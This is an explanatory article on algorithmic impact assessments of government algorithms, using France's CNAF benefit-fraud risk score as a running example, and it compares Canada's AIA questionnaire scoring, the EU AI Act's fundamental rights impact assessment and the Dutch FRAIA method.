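# Algorithmic impact assessment of government AI: gender, race, class and territory

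## What is an algorithmic impact assessment?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured study of how an algorithmic system is likely to affect people. It helps an organisation decide whether and how to use the system. Governments use algorithms to grade pupils, direct police, inform judges, allocate health care and check benefit claims. An AIA usually comes before such a system goes into use and sets out whom the system may harm and what the government will do about it.

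France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), runs a system of this kind. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) reports that an algorithm has given each recipient of family and housing benefits a risk score between zero and one since 2010. The current version, in use since January 2026, estimates the likelihood that a household has been overpaid by more than €600 in a six-month period, according to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). Inspectors receive lists of the highest scores. In 2024 the previous version led to about 166,000 checks, a third of them on site, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the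 digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raise a score. The group and fourteen other organisations challenged the algorithm in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more organisations joined later.

Assessors usually begin by describing what the system predicts, which data it uses and what officials do with the result. They identify the people it affects and the harms they might suffer, such as a mistaken demand for repayment or a home visit that finds nothing wrong. They plan remedies, such as dropping a variable, retraining inspectors or opening a route of appeal. Someone with authority then decides whether the system goes ahead, changes or stops. The agency publishes the assessment and reviews it after a set period or when the system changes.

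### Why government use differs

A household that depends on French family benefits has nowhere else to apply, whereas a dissatisfied insurance customer can often switch insurers. The state also has powers of compulsion. CNAF's network has 700 sworn inspectors with special powers, and Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply brief to the Conseil d'État, describes inspectors entering homes, reading any document they find, questioning neighbours and counting toothbrushes in the bathroom. CNAF had told the court that a check merely obliges a recipient to answer the inspector's requests, but the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, took the view that a check causes anxiety, intrudes on private life and can stigmatise.

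These powers come with legal duties. Public bodies must treat people in the same situation equally, and in many legal systems they must give notice, hear objections and explain their decisions. Discrimination and data protection law also bind companies, and a person with a poor credit record may have little choice of lender, so the contrast with business is only partial. Many government systems also come from private vendors, who may cite trade secrecy to avoid answering the public's questions.

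### The basic terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by country, and France's includes family situation, place of residence and vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. When CNAF rebuilt its model in 2025, its designers kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. They dropped sex and address because no benefit rule depends on them, and kept children's ages because some rules depend on those. They also dropped nationality because it is particularly sensitive, even though benefit rules differ for foreign nationals.

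Deleting a variable leaves its proxies in place. These are other variables correlated with it, as postcode may be with race or income. Most lone parents are women, so any variable that picks out lone parents also tends to pick out women. CNAF's model has no variable for lone parenthood as such, but separated parents are the most likely to declare maintenance payments. These payments raise the score in the part of the model that covers periods before the state began to pre-fill income declarations.

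Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected characteristic puts people who share it at an unjustified disadvantage. US law uses the related idea of disparate impact. Under French law, a difference in treatment is justified if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

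The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, for a check or for a benefit. In a question to the French Assemblée nationale, a deputy cited analyses of the earlier model by journalists and campaigners, which found that lone-parent families were 16% of recipients but received 36% of checks. If no household was checked more than once, their selection rate was about three times that of other recipients.

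A false positive is a person whom the system flags but who does not have the predicted trait. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee, 31% of lone-parent files contain a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Among 1,000 lone-parent files, about 690 therefore contain no such overpayment. If the system flagged 69 of those 690, the false positive rate would be 10%, regardless of how many of the other 310 it flagged.

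Two groups can have the same false positive rate but different selection rates if the trait is more common in one of them. CNAF relies on this explanation, which accounts for part of the gap in checks on lone parents but does not settle the legal question. In October 2025 the ombudsman concluded that CNAF had not shown that checking protected groups more heavily was necessary and appropriate, or that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net says this opinion confirms that the algorithm discriminates. The passages that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes are narrower. They reflect the rule of proof that once claimants establish facts suggesting discrimination, the defendant has to justify the practice.

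Class is a person's economic and social position, which researchers usually measure by income, education, occupation or receipt of benefits. CNAF regards its use as inevitable because so many benefits depend on income. Territory is the place where people live, including its services, policing, infrastructure and history. It can matter even in a model that doesn't use addresses. The claimants' brief argues that the score at which a household faces a check varies between local offices, so that two households with the same score may have different risks of being checked depending on where in France they live.

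### Where the idea came from

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, trace the method to earlier assessments of environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy effects. The oldest legal model is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". Agencies must do this before they commit themselves, and the public and outside experts can read the resulting environmental impact statement and object. Algorithmic impact assessments took their timing and audience from this model. Reisman and colleagues concede that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about difficult science.

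Privacy impact assessments applied the method to information systems. Assessors had to identify what personal data an agency collects, where the data go and what might go wrong. European data protection law added a requirement that organisations consult a regulator when they cannot reduce a high risk.

Equality impact assessments are not on Reisman and colleagues' list, but they contributed the practice of examining a policy group by group, which the environmental and privacy models lacked. The Northern Ireland Act 1998, for example, led public authorities there to assess how their policies affect people of different religions, sexes, ages and racial groups. Work on algorithms combined these approaches in the late 2010s. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed algorithmic impact statements for predictive policing, a proposal that Reisman and colleagues cite as a complement to their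 own.

### The AI Now proposal of 2018

Reisman and colleagues wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, and addressed public agencies in particular. Their process starts with a pre-acquisition review, while the agency can still refuse the system or renegotiate the contract. It also covers systems that agencies acquire without buying them. They justify this with a case from New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the police its platform free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

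During the review, the agency discloses four things in a fixed order. It first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", then describes each system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable. Next, it assesses possible inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and says how it will address them. Finally, it proposes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

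The definition comes first because an agency could avoid the whole process by making it too narrow. A very broad definition would include a spell-checker, while one that covered only the profiling of individuals would miss policing tools that score places. Reisman and colleagues also want the "system" to include the people who act on its output. The French dispute shows why, because it concerns whether the score influences inspectors, which nobody could settle from the source code alone. Of the files that scored 0.9 or more under the previous model, 63% were checked within twelve months, against 28% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. CNAF cites the 37% of top-scoring files that were not checked as evidence that inspectors decide for themselves, while the claimants argue that the score influences them because the rate of checks rises with it.

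The public can then respond to the disclosures and ask for more evidence during a comment period. In the due process challenge period that follows, people can go to an oversight body or a court if an agency has hidden a system, accepted sweeping claims of trade secrecy or overlooked a serious harm, and will not correct the problem. Reisman and colleagues included this stage because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. They also want agencies to renew each assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with only a light update where little has changed. The proposal had no legal force, but Canada's federal government soon made a questionnaire-based AIA compulsory for many of its own systems.

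### Ten components

Data & Society, another New York research institute, took a different approach in 2021. *Assembling Accountability* compares impact assessments across several fields and identifies ten components they all share. The institute prescribes no single arrangement, arguing that no one process would suit every domain. Choices about the same ten components arose when CNAF redesigned its model, although it did so through an in-house ethics process.

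| Component | What has to be settled | In the French case |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | What gives the assessment its authority | Data protection and discrimination law; CNAF's ethics charter |
| Actors and forum | Who answers for the system, and to whom | CNAF, to an ethics committee that first met in March 2025 |
| Catalysing event | What sets the assessment off | Benefit reforms that made the old model out of date |
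| Time frame | When it happens, and how often | During design in 2025, with monitoring planned after launch |
| Public access | What outsiders can read | Source code, variables, weights and committee minutes |
| Public consultation | Whose views assessors seek | Recipients' representatives on the committee |
| Method | How assessors gather evidence | Counting groups among the highest scores |
| Assessors | Who does the work | CNAF's statisticians, with outside experts on the committee |
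| Impacts | What assessors measure | Lone parents' share of the highest scores |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and how they obtain a remedy | Intrusive checks and repayment demands; a challenge in court |

The last two rows differ because Data & Society distinguishes an impact, which an institution has chosen to define and measure, from a harm, which is what happens to people. For a hiring algorithm, the impact might be unequal error rates for men and women, and the harm would be unfair exclusion from a job.

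CNAF's figures show that an impact can shrink as a share of those checked while the number of people affected grows. The working group expected lone-parent families to make up about half of those checked if CNAF checked the top 1% of households by score (138,000), and 40 to 43% if it checked the top 5% (690,000). The number of lone-parent families checked would therefore rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

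Data & Society also point out that a system can do harm even when it works exactly as specified. Accurate facial recognition can deter people from joining a protest, and an accurate benefits score can lead an inspector to visit someone who made an honest mistake on a form.

### Audits, bias tests and registers

People often confuse the AIA with several instruments that overlap with it. One of these, the bias test, is a measurement. CNAF's statisticians ran one when they counted lone-parent families among the highest scores, and the working group asked for the same test on nationality and disability.

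An audit checks a system, usually an existing one, against some standard, and the auditor is often an outsider. La Quadrature du Net did something close to this in 2023, when it obtained the source code of earlier versions of the French algorithm and analysed how they scored people. An auditor may test for bias, but also examine data quality, contracts or the conduct of inspectors.

European data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky processing of personal data. CNAF's DPIA for its model covers the risk of discrimination. Reisman and colleagues object that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public and that the process has no built-in review by outside researchers. The EU's AI Act provides for a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) by certain deployers, the bodies that use AI systems.

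A public algorithm register is a list of the systems a government uses. Seattle began to publish a simple list of its surveillance technologies under a city ordinance, and Reisman and colleagues considered even this a major asset to researchers and the public. Residents would learn from a register entry for the French score that it exists, what it is for and who runs it. CNAF has disclosed far more about this model, but publishing one model's code does not show which other algorithms the French state is running.

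An AIA can draw on all of these, and it leads to a decision about use. For the French score, one option is to replace it with random checks on households. CNAF already checks 6,000 files a year at random, and it built the new model from two years of the results. The working group discussed random selection as the only real alternative to using recipients' economic situation, and noted that it would mean giving up targeting altogether. On CNAF's figures, fewer than one random check in five would find a large, long-running overpayment. Officials have to judge whether a better success rate justifies concentrating home visits on poor households and lone parents, because a bias test cannot determine this. An AIA requires them to record that judgement in writing before the visits begin.

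## How does Canada's questionnaire set an impact level?

Canada's federal departments must complete an AIA in the form of an online questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The answers carry points, and the total puts the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines how much outside review the system needs, whether an official must make the final decision and who has to approve its use.

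The duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, maintains both the Directive and the questionnaire. It reviews the Directive every two years, according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024). The fourth review led to an update in summer 2025, according to the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body.

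### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies even if an official makes the final decision, as long as the system supplies a score, summary or recommendation. A risk score like the French one would count, because the guide's examples include scores about clients and decisions to investigate someone. The Directive also covers pilots that affect real people, but not research projects or systems that merely apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

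This coverage has large gaps. The Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces, or provincial and municipal governments. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

A system that a department built or bought before April 2020 comes under the Directive only when the department significantly modifies it, for example by applying it to a new group of clients. Until then, the department has no deadline to make it comply. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's side-by-side comparison of the old and proposed wording, shows that the 2023 amendments gave departments until 25 April 2024 to bring already covered systems from before 25 April 2023 into line with new rules on explanations, bias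 testing, data governance, peer review and GBA Plus.

### How the points add up

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, which cover what the department is doing to manage the risks. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77.

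The last column of the table gives scores for an invented system that picks out disability benefit claims for closer checks.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
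| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 64 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **64** |

The raw score of 90 is 53.3% of 169, which falls within Level III (51% to 75%). A department may take 15% off the raw score if its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. The invented department has 64 of 77 mitigation points, or 83.1%, so its raw score falls by 13.5 points to 76.5. This is 45.3% of 169, which puts the system at Level II (26% to 50%).

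A department receives the full deduction if it has at least 62 mitigation points, and otherwise receives none. The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and any system with a raw score between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice. At the start of the design phase, many of the mitigation questions begin with "Will you", so the early score rests partly on promises. Before launch, departments answer again based on what they have done, and they publish that second version. Only a new AIA can change the impact level, so carrying out the measures that a level requires does not by itself lower it.

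### What the weights favour

Data questions carry slightly more points in total than impact questions (55 against 52) and more points each on average (3.4 against 2.6). Some data questions directly concern discrimination. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the training data represent the people the system serves and whether biases in the data could lead to discriminatory outcomes. Other data questions cover security classification, the number of data sources or links to other IT systems. Their answers matter for privacy and reliability but give little information about what happens to a person the system wrongly flags.

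The impact questions cover the affected person's rights, dignity, health and finances, how long the effects last, and whether they are reversible. A system that received the maximum for impact and no points in any other area would score 30.8% and reach only Level II. A system with such severe effects would normally score points in other areas too, but it could not reach Level III without them.

Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consults nobody, inside or outside government, can still score 67, or 87.0%, and could lose another five points and keep the deduction. The questionnaire includes separate questions on whether the department consulted the clients whom the system will affect most and those whom it will harm. A department that answers no must explain why in writing, which may embarrass it. Consulting people also doesn't guarantee that they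 have any influence.

Most of the available mitigation points come from documentation, data quality, privacy and procedural safeguards. Seven questions in the 2025 wording are just about the audit trail, which records how the system reached each decision. An audit trail helps a claimant who appeals, and a department that keeps good records is more likely to notice errors. But the deduction is the same whichever measures earn it. A department that encrypts and de-identifies data well can therefore lower the impact level of a system that may discriminate, even if it has done little about the discrimination.

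The Secretariat lists testing, monitoring and a means of challenging decisions among the requirements that apply at every level, and the mitigation questions cover similar measures. A department can therefore earn part of its deduction by doing what the Directive already requires.

### When the answer is unknown

The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. In the mitigation areas this is cautious, because a department that is unsure whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. In the risk areas it has the opposite effect, because an unknown harm is scored as a small one.

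Suppose the department in the example has never studied what happens to disabled claimants wrongly selected for a check, so it doesn't know how long their payments stop or whether their health suffers. If choosing the lowest options cut the system's impact score from 28 to 20, the raw score would fall from 90 to 82, or 48.5%. Because the department knew less about the system's effects, the system would be at Level II before any deduction.

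This matters most for harms that are hard to detect. A department may have adequate figures for women and for disabled people but very few for disabled women in remote communities. It may also have no record of people who gave up on a claim after an intrusive check. Researching these groups can raise a system's score, so a department that wants a low impact level has a reason not to do the research.

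The 2025 wording reduces the problem for some questions. Departments can answer "unsure" when asked whether their data are representative or biased, but they must explain why, so readers of the published assessment can at least see what the department doesn't know. Giving uncertain answers a middle or high score would be more cautious, but it would also put some harmless systems in higher levels until someone had studied them.

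### What each level requires

The table below follows the text the Secretariat proposed in November 2024, before the 2025 update. An assistant deputy minister is a senior official in charge of a programme, a deputy head runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0% to 25% | 26% to 50% | 51% to 75% | 76% to 100% |
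| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| GBA Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs clients to an explanation of the system | Notice that also directs clients to an explanation of the system |
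| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already had the same thresholds as the 2024 proposal for peer review, GBA Plus and a human final decision. But it required no notice or special approval at Level I, and it let departments avoid expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2024 proposal dropped that alternative.

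In the invented example, the deduction leaves the duties on peer review and GBA Plus in place. However, the system may now decide alone which claims to check, and the official in charge of the programme can approve the system without going to the head of the department. A high mitigation score can remove the requirement that a person decide, and a department can earn that score largely through records and data management.

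That requirement may also achieve less than it seems to. The French inspectors already decide for themselves whether to act on a score, and the parties to that case still disagree about how much the score influences them. The 2024 proposal would address part of this problem. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output for accuracy and be able to override it. At every impact level, departments would have to record overrides and use them to identify faults.

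Peer reviewers are the main outside check on the score. Their first task is to compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. The department then publishes the full review or a plain-language summary before launch.

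But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment and past involvement in the project as possible conflicts of interest, which reviewers must disclose, and recommends experts from outside the department. It also strongly recommends more than one reviewer at every level that requires review, since few people know both machine learning and the ethics of public policy. Level I requires no review, so no outsider has to check whether ignorance or error produced a falsely low score.

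### Where GBA Plus enters

Several steps in this procedure involve GBA Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people by gender and other identity factors. The Secretariat advises departments to involve their diversity and inclusion specialists while they answer the questionnaire. One mitigation question is whether the department has carried out a GBA Plus of its data and published the findings. From Level II upwards, the Directive requires a full analysis of how the system, its data and the final decision may affect different population groups, along with measures to address the risks. The department must also identify any gaps in the data.

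The impact score determines whether a department must carry out a GBA Plus, but a careful GBA Plus might reveal that a system harms a particular group, which would raise the score. A department that has not looked for such harm can therefore give the lowest-scoring answers, arrive at Level I and have no duty to look. It could avoid this by doing the analysis first. The advice to involve specialists early supports this, but it is not a requirement.

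The choice of traits also matters for class and territory, because a department can answer every question without testing for income or region. Kaye (2024) notes in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that GBA Plus can cover economic status, geography and education as well as sex, age, disability and race. The questionnaire's examples are narrower. A question on whether the system performs fairly for people with "intersectional identity factors" names gender, age, race, language, ethnicity and disability. The 2024 wording of the GBA Plus requirement recommends data broken down by gender and mentions age, disability and race. Neither list is exhaustive, so a department may still test for income or region.

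Another question covers whether any variable in the system could be a proxy for a protected characteristic. A department would naturally examine postcodes here, but it has less reason to consider what they reveal about income unless it treats economic position as protected.

Departments have rarely published their GBA Plus findings. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, had asked for such reports with little success before the immigration department released one for a system that sorts work permit applications. Tao called the disclosure "unheard of", according to Kaye.

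### Publishing, updating and enforcement

Departments must publish the final AIA on the government's open data portal, in English and French, before the system goes into use. They must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. Each department sets its own schedule, although the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that affect many people.

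Retraining a model does not count as a significant change if its capabilities and functioning stay much the same, so departments don't have to repeat the assessment after every routine update. But a retrained model may select different people while performing the same task. Departments therefore also depend on their monitoring to detect a shift in who bears the burden.

The public sees the published AIA only after the design is finished. Under the AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal, residents could comment and then challenge an agency that ignored them, but the Canadian rules contain neither stage. If an outsider finds an error in the AIA, the department has no duty to answer.

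The Directive also gives the public little to enforce. In *Directive*, a legal article that uses the Canadian rules as its example, Mabkhout (2026) explains that directives are internal instructions to officials. Breaking them can bring administrative penalties but usually not judicial ones, and they create no rights for third parties. Someone who loses a benefit can still ask a court to review that decision, and the court may consider whether it was fair or discriminatory. But that person cannot ordinarily win just because the department skipped its AIA.

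### Is a score worth having?

The main argument for a score is that it matches the strictness of the requirements to a system's risk. Dawn Hall, a Treasury Board adviser who works on the AIA, told Kaye that scoring is an important way to do this. Without it, the government would have to impose the full set of duties on every minor tool or let each department decide which systems are serious. A questionnaire is also quicker than a peer review, for which the Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months. Because all departments answer the same questions, a reader can compare an immigration system with one for veterans' benefits and see which answers account for the difference in their scores.

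Departments had published 22 AIAs by the time of Kaye's article in August 2024, nearly half of them about immigration systems. Although Tao has criticised the process, the AIAs were Tao's main public source of information about the systems that affect clients' cases. They were useful because of the written answers, which the government could require without calculating a score.

Critics object that the number looks more exact than it is. The points reflect officials' views of each question's relative importance, not measured harm. Adding them together also assumes that a low score for data security can make up for a high score on human rights. Small differences can have large consequences. A score of 85 is 50.3%, in the gap between the published bands for Levels II and III, while two more points would put the system clearly in Level III. Any system of graded duties needs a cut-off somewhere,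 so this is more a reason to treat borderline scores with care than to abandon scoring. One remedy would be to let a single very severe answer set a minimum level, whatever the total.

Self-scoring is the more serious weakness. The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for the assessment, and usually wants the system to go ahead. A lower impact level means less work and fewer people who can refuse permission. An official can arrive at a lower level without being dishonest, since many questions require a choice between "moderate" and "high" impact on which reasonable people could differ. The World Privacy Forum, the research group that published Kaye's article, warns that scores can create risk when people make errors or misread them, especially if guidance is poor.

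Benoit Deshaies, who helped to oversee the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had risen over five years but remained uneven. IT departments often completed the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the task. He and Hall both credited the improvement to teams that combine lawyers, programme specialists and computer scientists, and Hall cited the immigration department as an example.

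The questionnaire has grown from around 57 questions in the first version, preserved in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, to 85 in a later edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and 106 in the present one. Officials added questions on personal information and de-identified data, and adjusted the scoring at the same time. More questions give reviewers more to check, but they don't make the answers more accurate. Deshaies and Hall were judging their own programme, and Kaye's article doesn't systematically compare early and recent assessments. Departments don't have to work with Deshaies and Hall's team, although Deshaies suggested that assessments are more robust when they do.

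## What must public bodies in Europe assess?

From 2 December 2027, before public bodies in the European Union first use a high-risk AI system, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires this assessment, which it calls a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The public body describes how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and what the body will do if harm occurs, then sends the results to a regulator. Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, a FRIA produces no score or impact level.

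### Which deployers and which systems

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital or housing association may therefore have to make a FRIA. Banks and insurers must also make one if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to sort job applicants does not have to, although the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

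Article 27 applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. It excludes critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, although Annex III lists it too. It also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a public hospital may need no FRIA for diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

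The entry on public benefits, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of official examples, classes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The French score applies to people who already receive benefits, but the same reasoning probably covers it, since a check can end in a demand for repayment.

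Some systems may still fall outside the rules. The Act applies only to AI, and an agency could argue that a simple statistical formula does not qualify. Article 6(3) also lets providers, the bodies that develop or sell AI systems, exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include software that translates applications or summarises medical reports for a case handler. Someone could still lose a benefit if a busy official relied on a poor summary. Providers cannot use this exemption for systems that profile individuals, which should keep most benefit scores within the rules.

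The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warns that, without further guidance, these classification rules could create loopholes. It wants regulators to apply the filter narrowly. It also wants them to interpret the definition of AI broadly, because even less complex systems can discriminate.

### The six elements

Article 27 lists what a FRIA must contain. The right-hand column of the table shows what each element would involve for the French benefits score.

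| Required element | For the French score |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | How local offices receive lists of high scores and choose households to check |
| The period and frequency of use | How long CNAF plans to use the model and how often it scores each household |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context | Lone parents, unemployed people and households on the minimum income, among others |
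| The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | Intrusive visits, anxiety and mistaken repayment demands |
| Human oversight, following the instructions for use | How inspectors can disregard a score |
| Measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who corrects a mistaken demand and where a household can complain |

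The deployer may reuse an earlier FRIA for a similar case or rely on an impact assessment by the provider. It must update the FRIA if it thinks any of the six elements has changed. So, as in Canada, the organisation that runs the system decides when its assessment is out of date.

None of the six elements covers whether the system is necessary or whether a less harmful method would work as well. The last element deals with what happens after a risk has materialised, not how to prevent it. The list is short partly because providers have separate duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy. But a provider may know little about how inspectors behave in a particular office, and it does not decide whether an agency should score households at all.

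After completing the FRIA, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, and submits a completed official template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the FRIA or the deployer to wait for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from notifying the authority if it has allowed early use of the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

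### What the public can see

Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database before they begin. They must enter their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where there is one, a summary of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. The list does not require them to publish either assessment in full. Private deployers do not have to register unless they act on behalf of a public authority, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A private school could therefore carry out a FRIA without parents ever seeing it.

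Authorities in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control disclose less to the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, they register in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. They enter their contact details and the link to the provider's entry, but neither summary. They still have to make a FRIA and notify the regulator, but someone whom the police score as likely to reoffend cannot learn from the database that the system exists or which groups the police thought it might harm.

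Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need, and it must get them from the deployer where necessary. They also keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to the deployer. The French rights ombudsman, for example, could use both routes.

### What changed in 2026

The FRIA was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

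Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the rules when their design changes significantly. If public authorities use them, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. CNAF's current model went into use in January 2026, so it could run for more than four and a half years before the final deadline. It is somewhat unclear whether such an agency would have to make a FRIA in 2030, because Article 27 applies to the "first use" of a system, which would be long past. The more natural reading is that it would, since the deadline covers deployers' obligations and makes no exception for FRIAs.

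In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It argues that this made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs without helping the rules take effect. The argument has some merit, because a FRIA is less useful if the regulator that should receive it does not yet exist, and the deployer needs information that the provider has no duty to supply until the provider's own obligations begin.

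EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by European Digital Rights, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, replies that the EU should have dealt with these problems through timely guidance and properly funded authorities. The groups also warn that the delay gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline. The 2030 date limits this advantage for public authorities, but people would be exposed to the effects of unassessed systems until then.

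The regulation also changed how a FRIA relates to a DPIA. The original text said that the FRIA should "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. Deployers may now cross-reference the relevant parts of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. This could save work without any loss. CNAF's DPIA, for instance, already covers the risk of discrimination.

EDRi and its partners accept this where the DPIA covers the same issues, and they welcome the decision to keep the FRIA despite industry pressure to remove it. They worry that deployers will refer to the DPIA and skip the rest of the FRIA. A DPIA deals with the processing of personal data, and the groups say that most organisations concentrate on data security when they write one. But a person can also lose a benefit because an agency automated a decision badly, even if it handled their data lawfully. The amended text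 allows cross-references only for obligations that the DPIA has already met, so a deployer cannot replace the whole FRIA with a DPIA, though much will depend on whether regulators check that deployers comply.

They will be checking answers on a template that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has to write. The template is still a draft, and *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from the European Commission, invites comments on it. The template matters more than most official forms because Article 27 is so brief. Even before the amendments, *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticised the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Searching questions in the template could make up for some of this, but they cannot extend the duty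 to deployers that the Act leaves out.

### The Dutch discussion method

The Netherlands had a more demanding method before the AI Act existed. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. It guides a discussion that a team holds while it can still change or abandon its plans. Each group of questions lists who should answer it, such as the project leader, a data scientist, a legal adviser, a domain expert or the data protection officer. Bringing in an interest group or a panel of citizens is optional.

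The four parts of the discussion cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, how officials will act on the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The French score illustrates what a benefits agency would have to answer.

In the first part, the team would state the problem, the aim, the public values involved and the legal basis. It would have to say whether it wants to find only overpayments caused by fraud or also those caused by honest mistakes, because a visit from a sworn inspector is a harsh response to a mistake. It would also name the person ultimately responsible for the algorithm.

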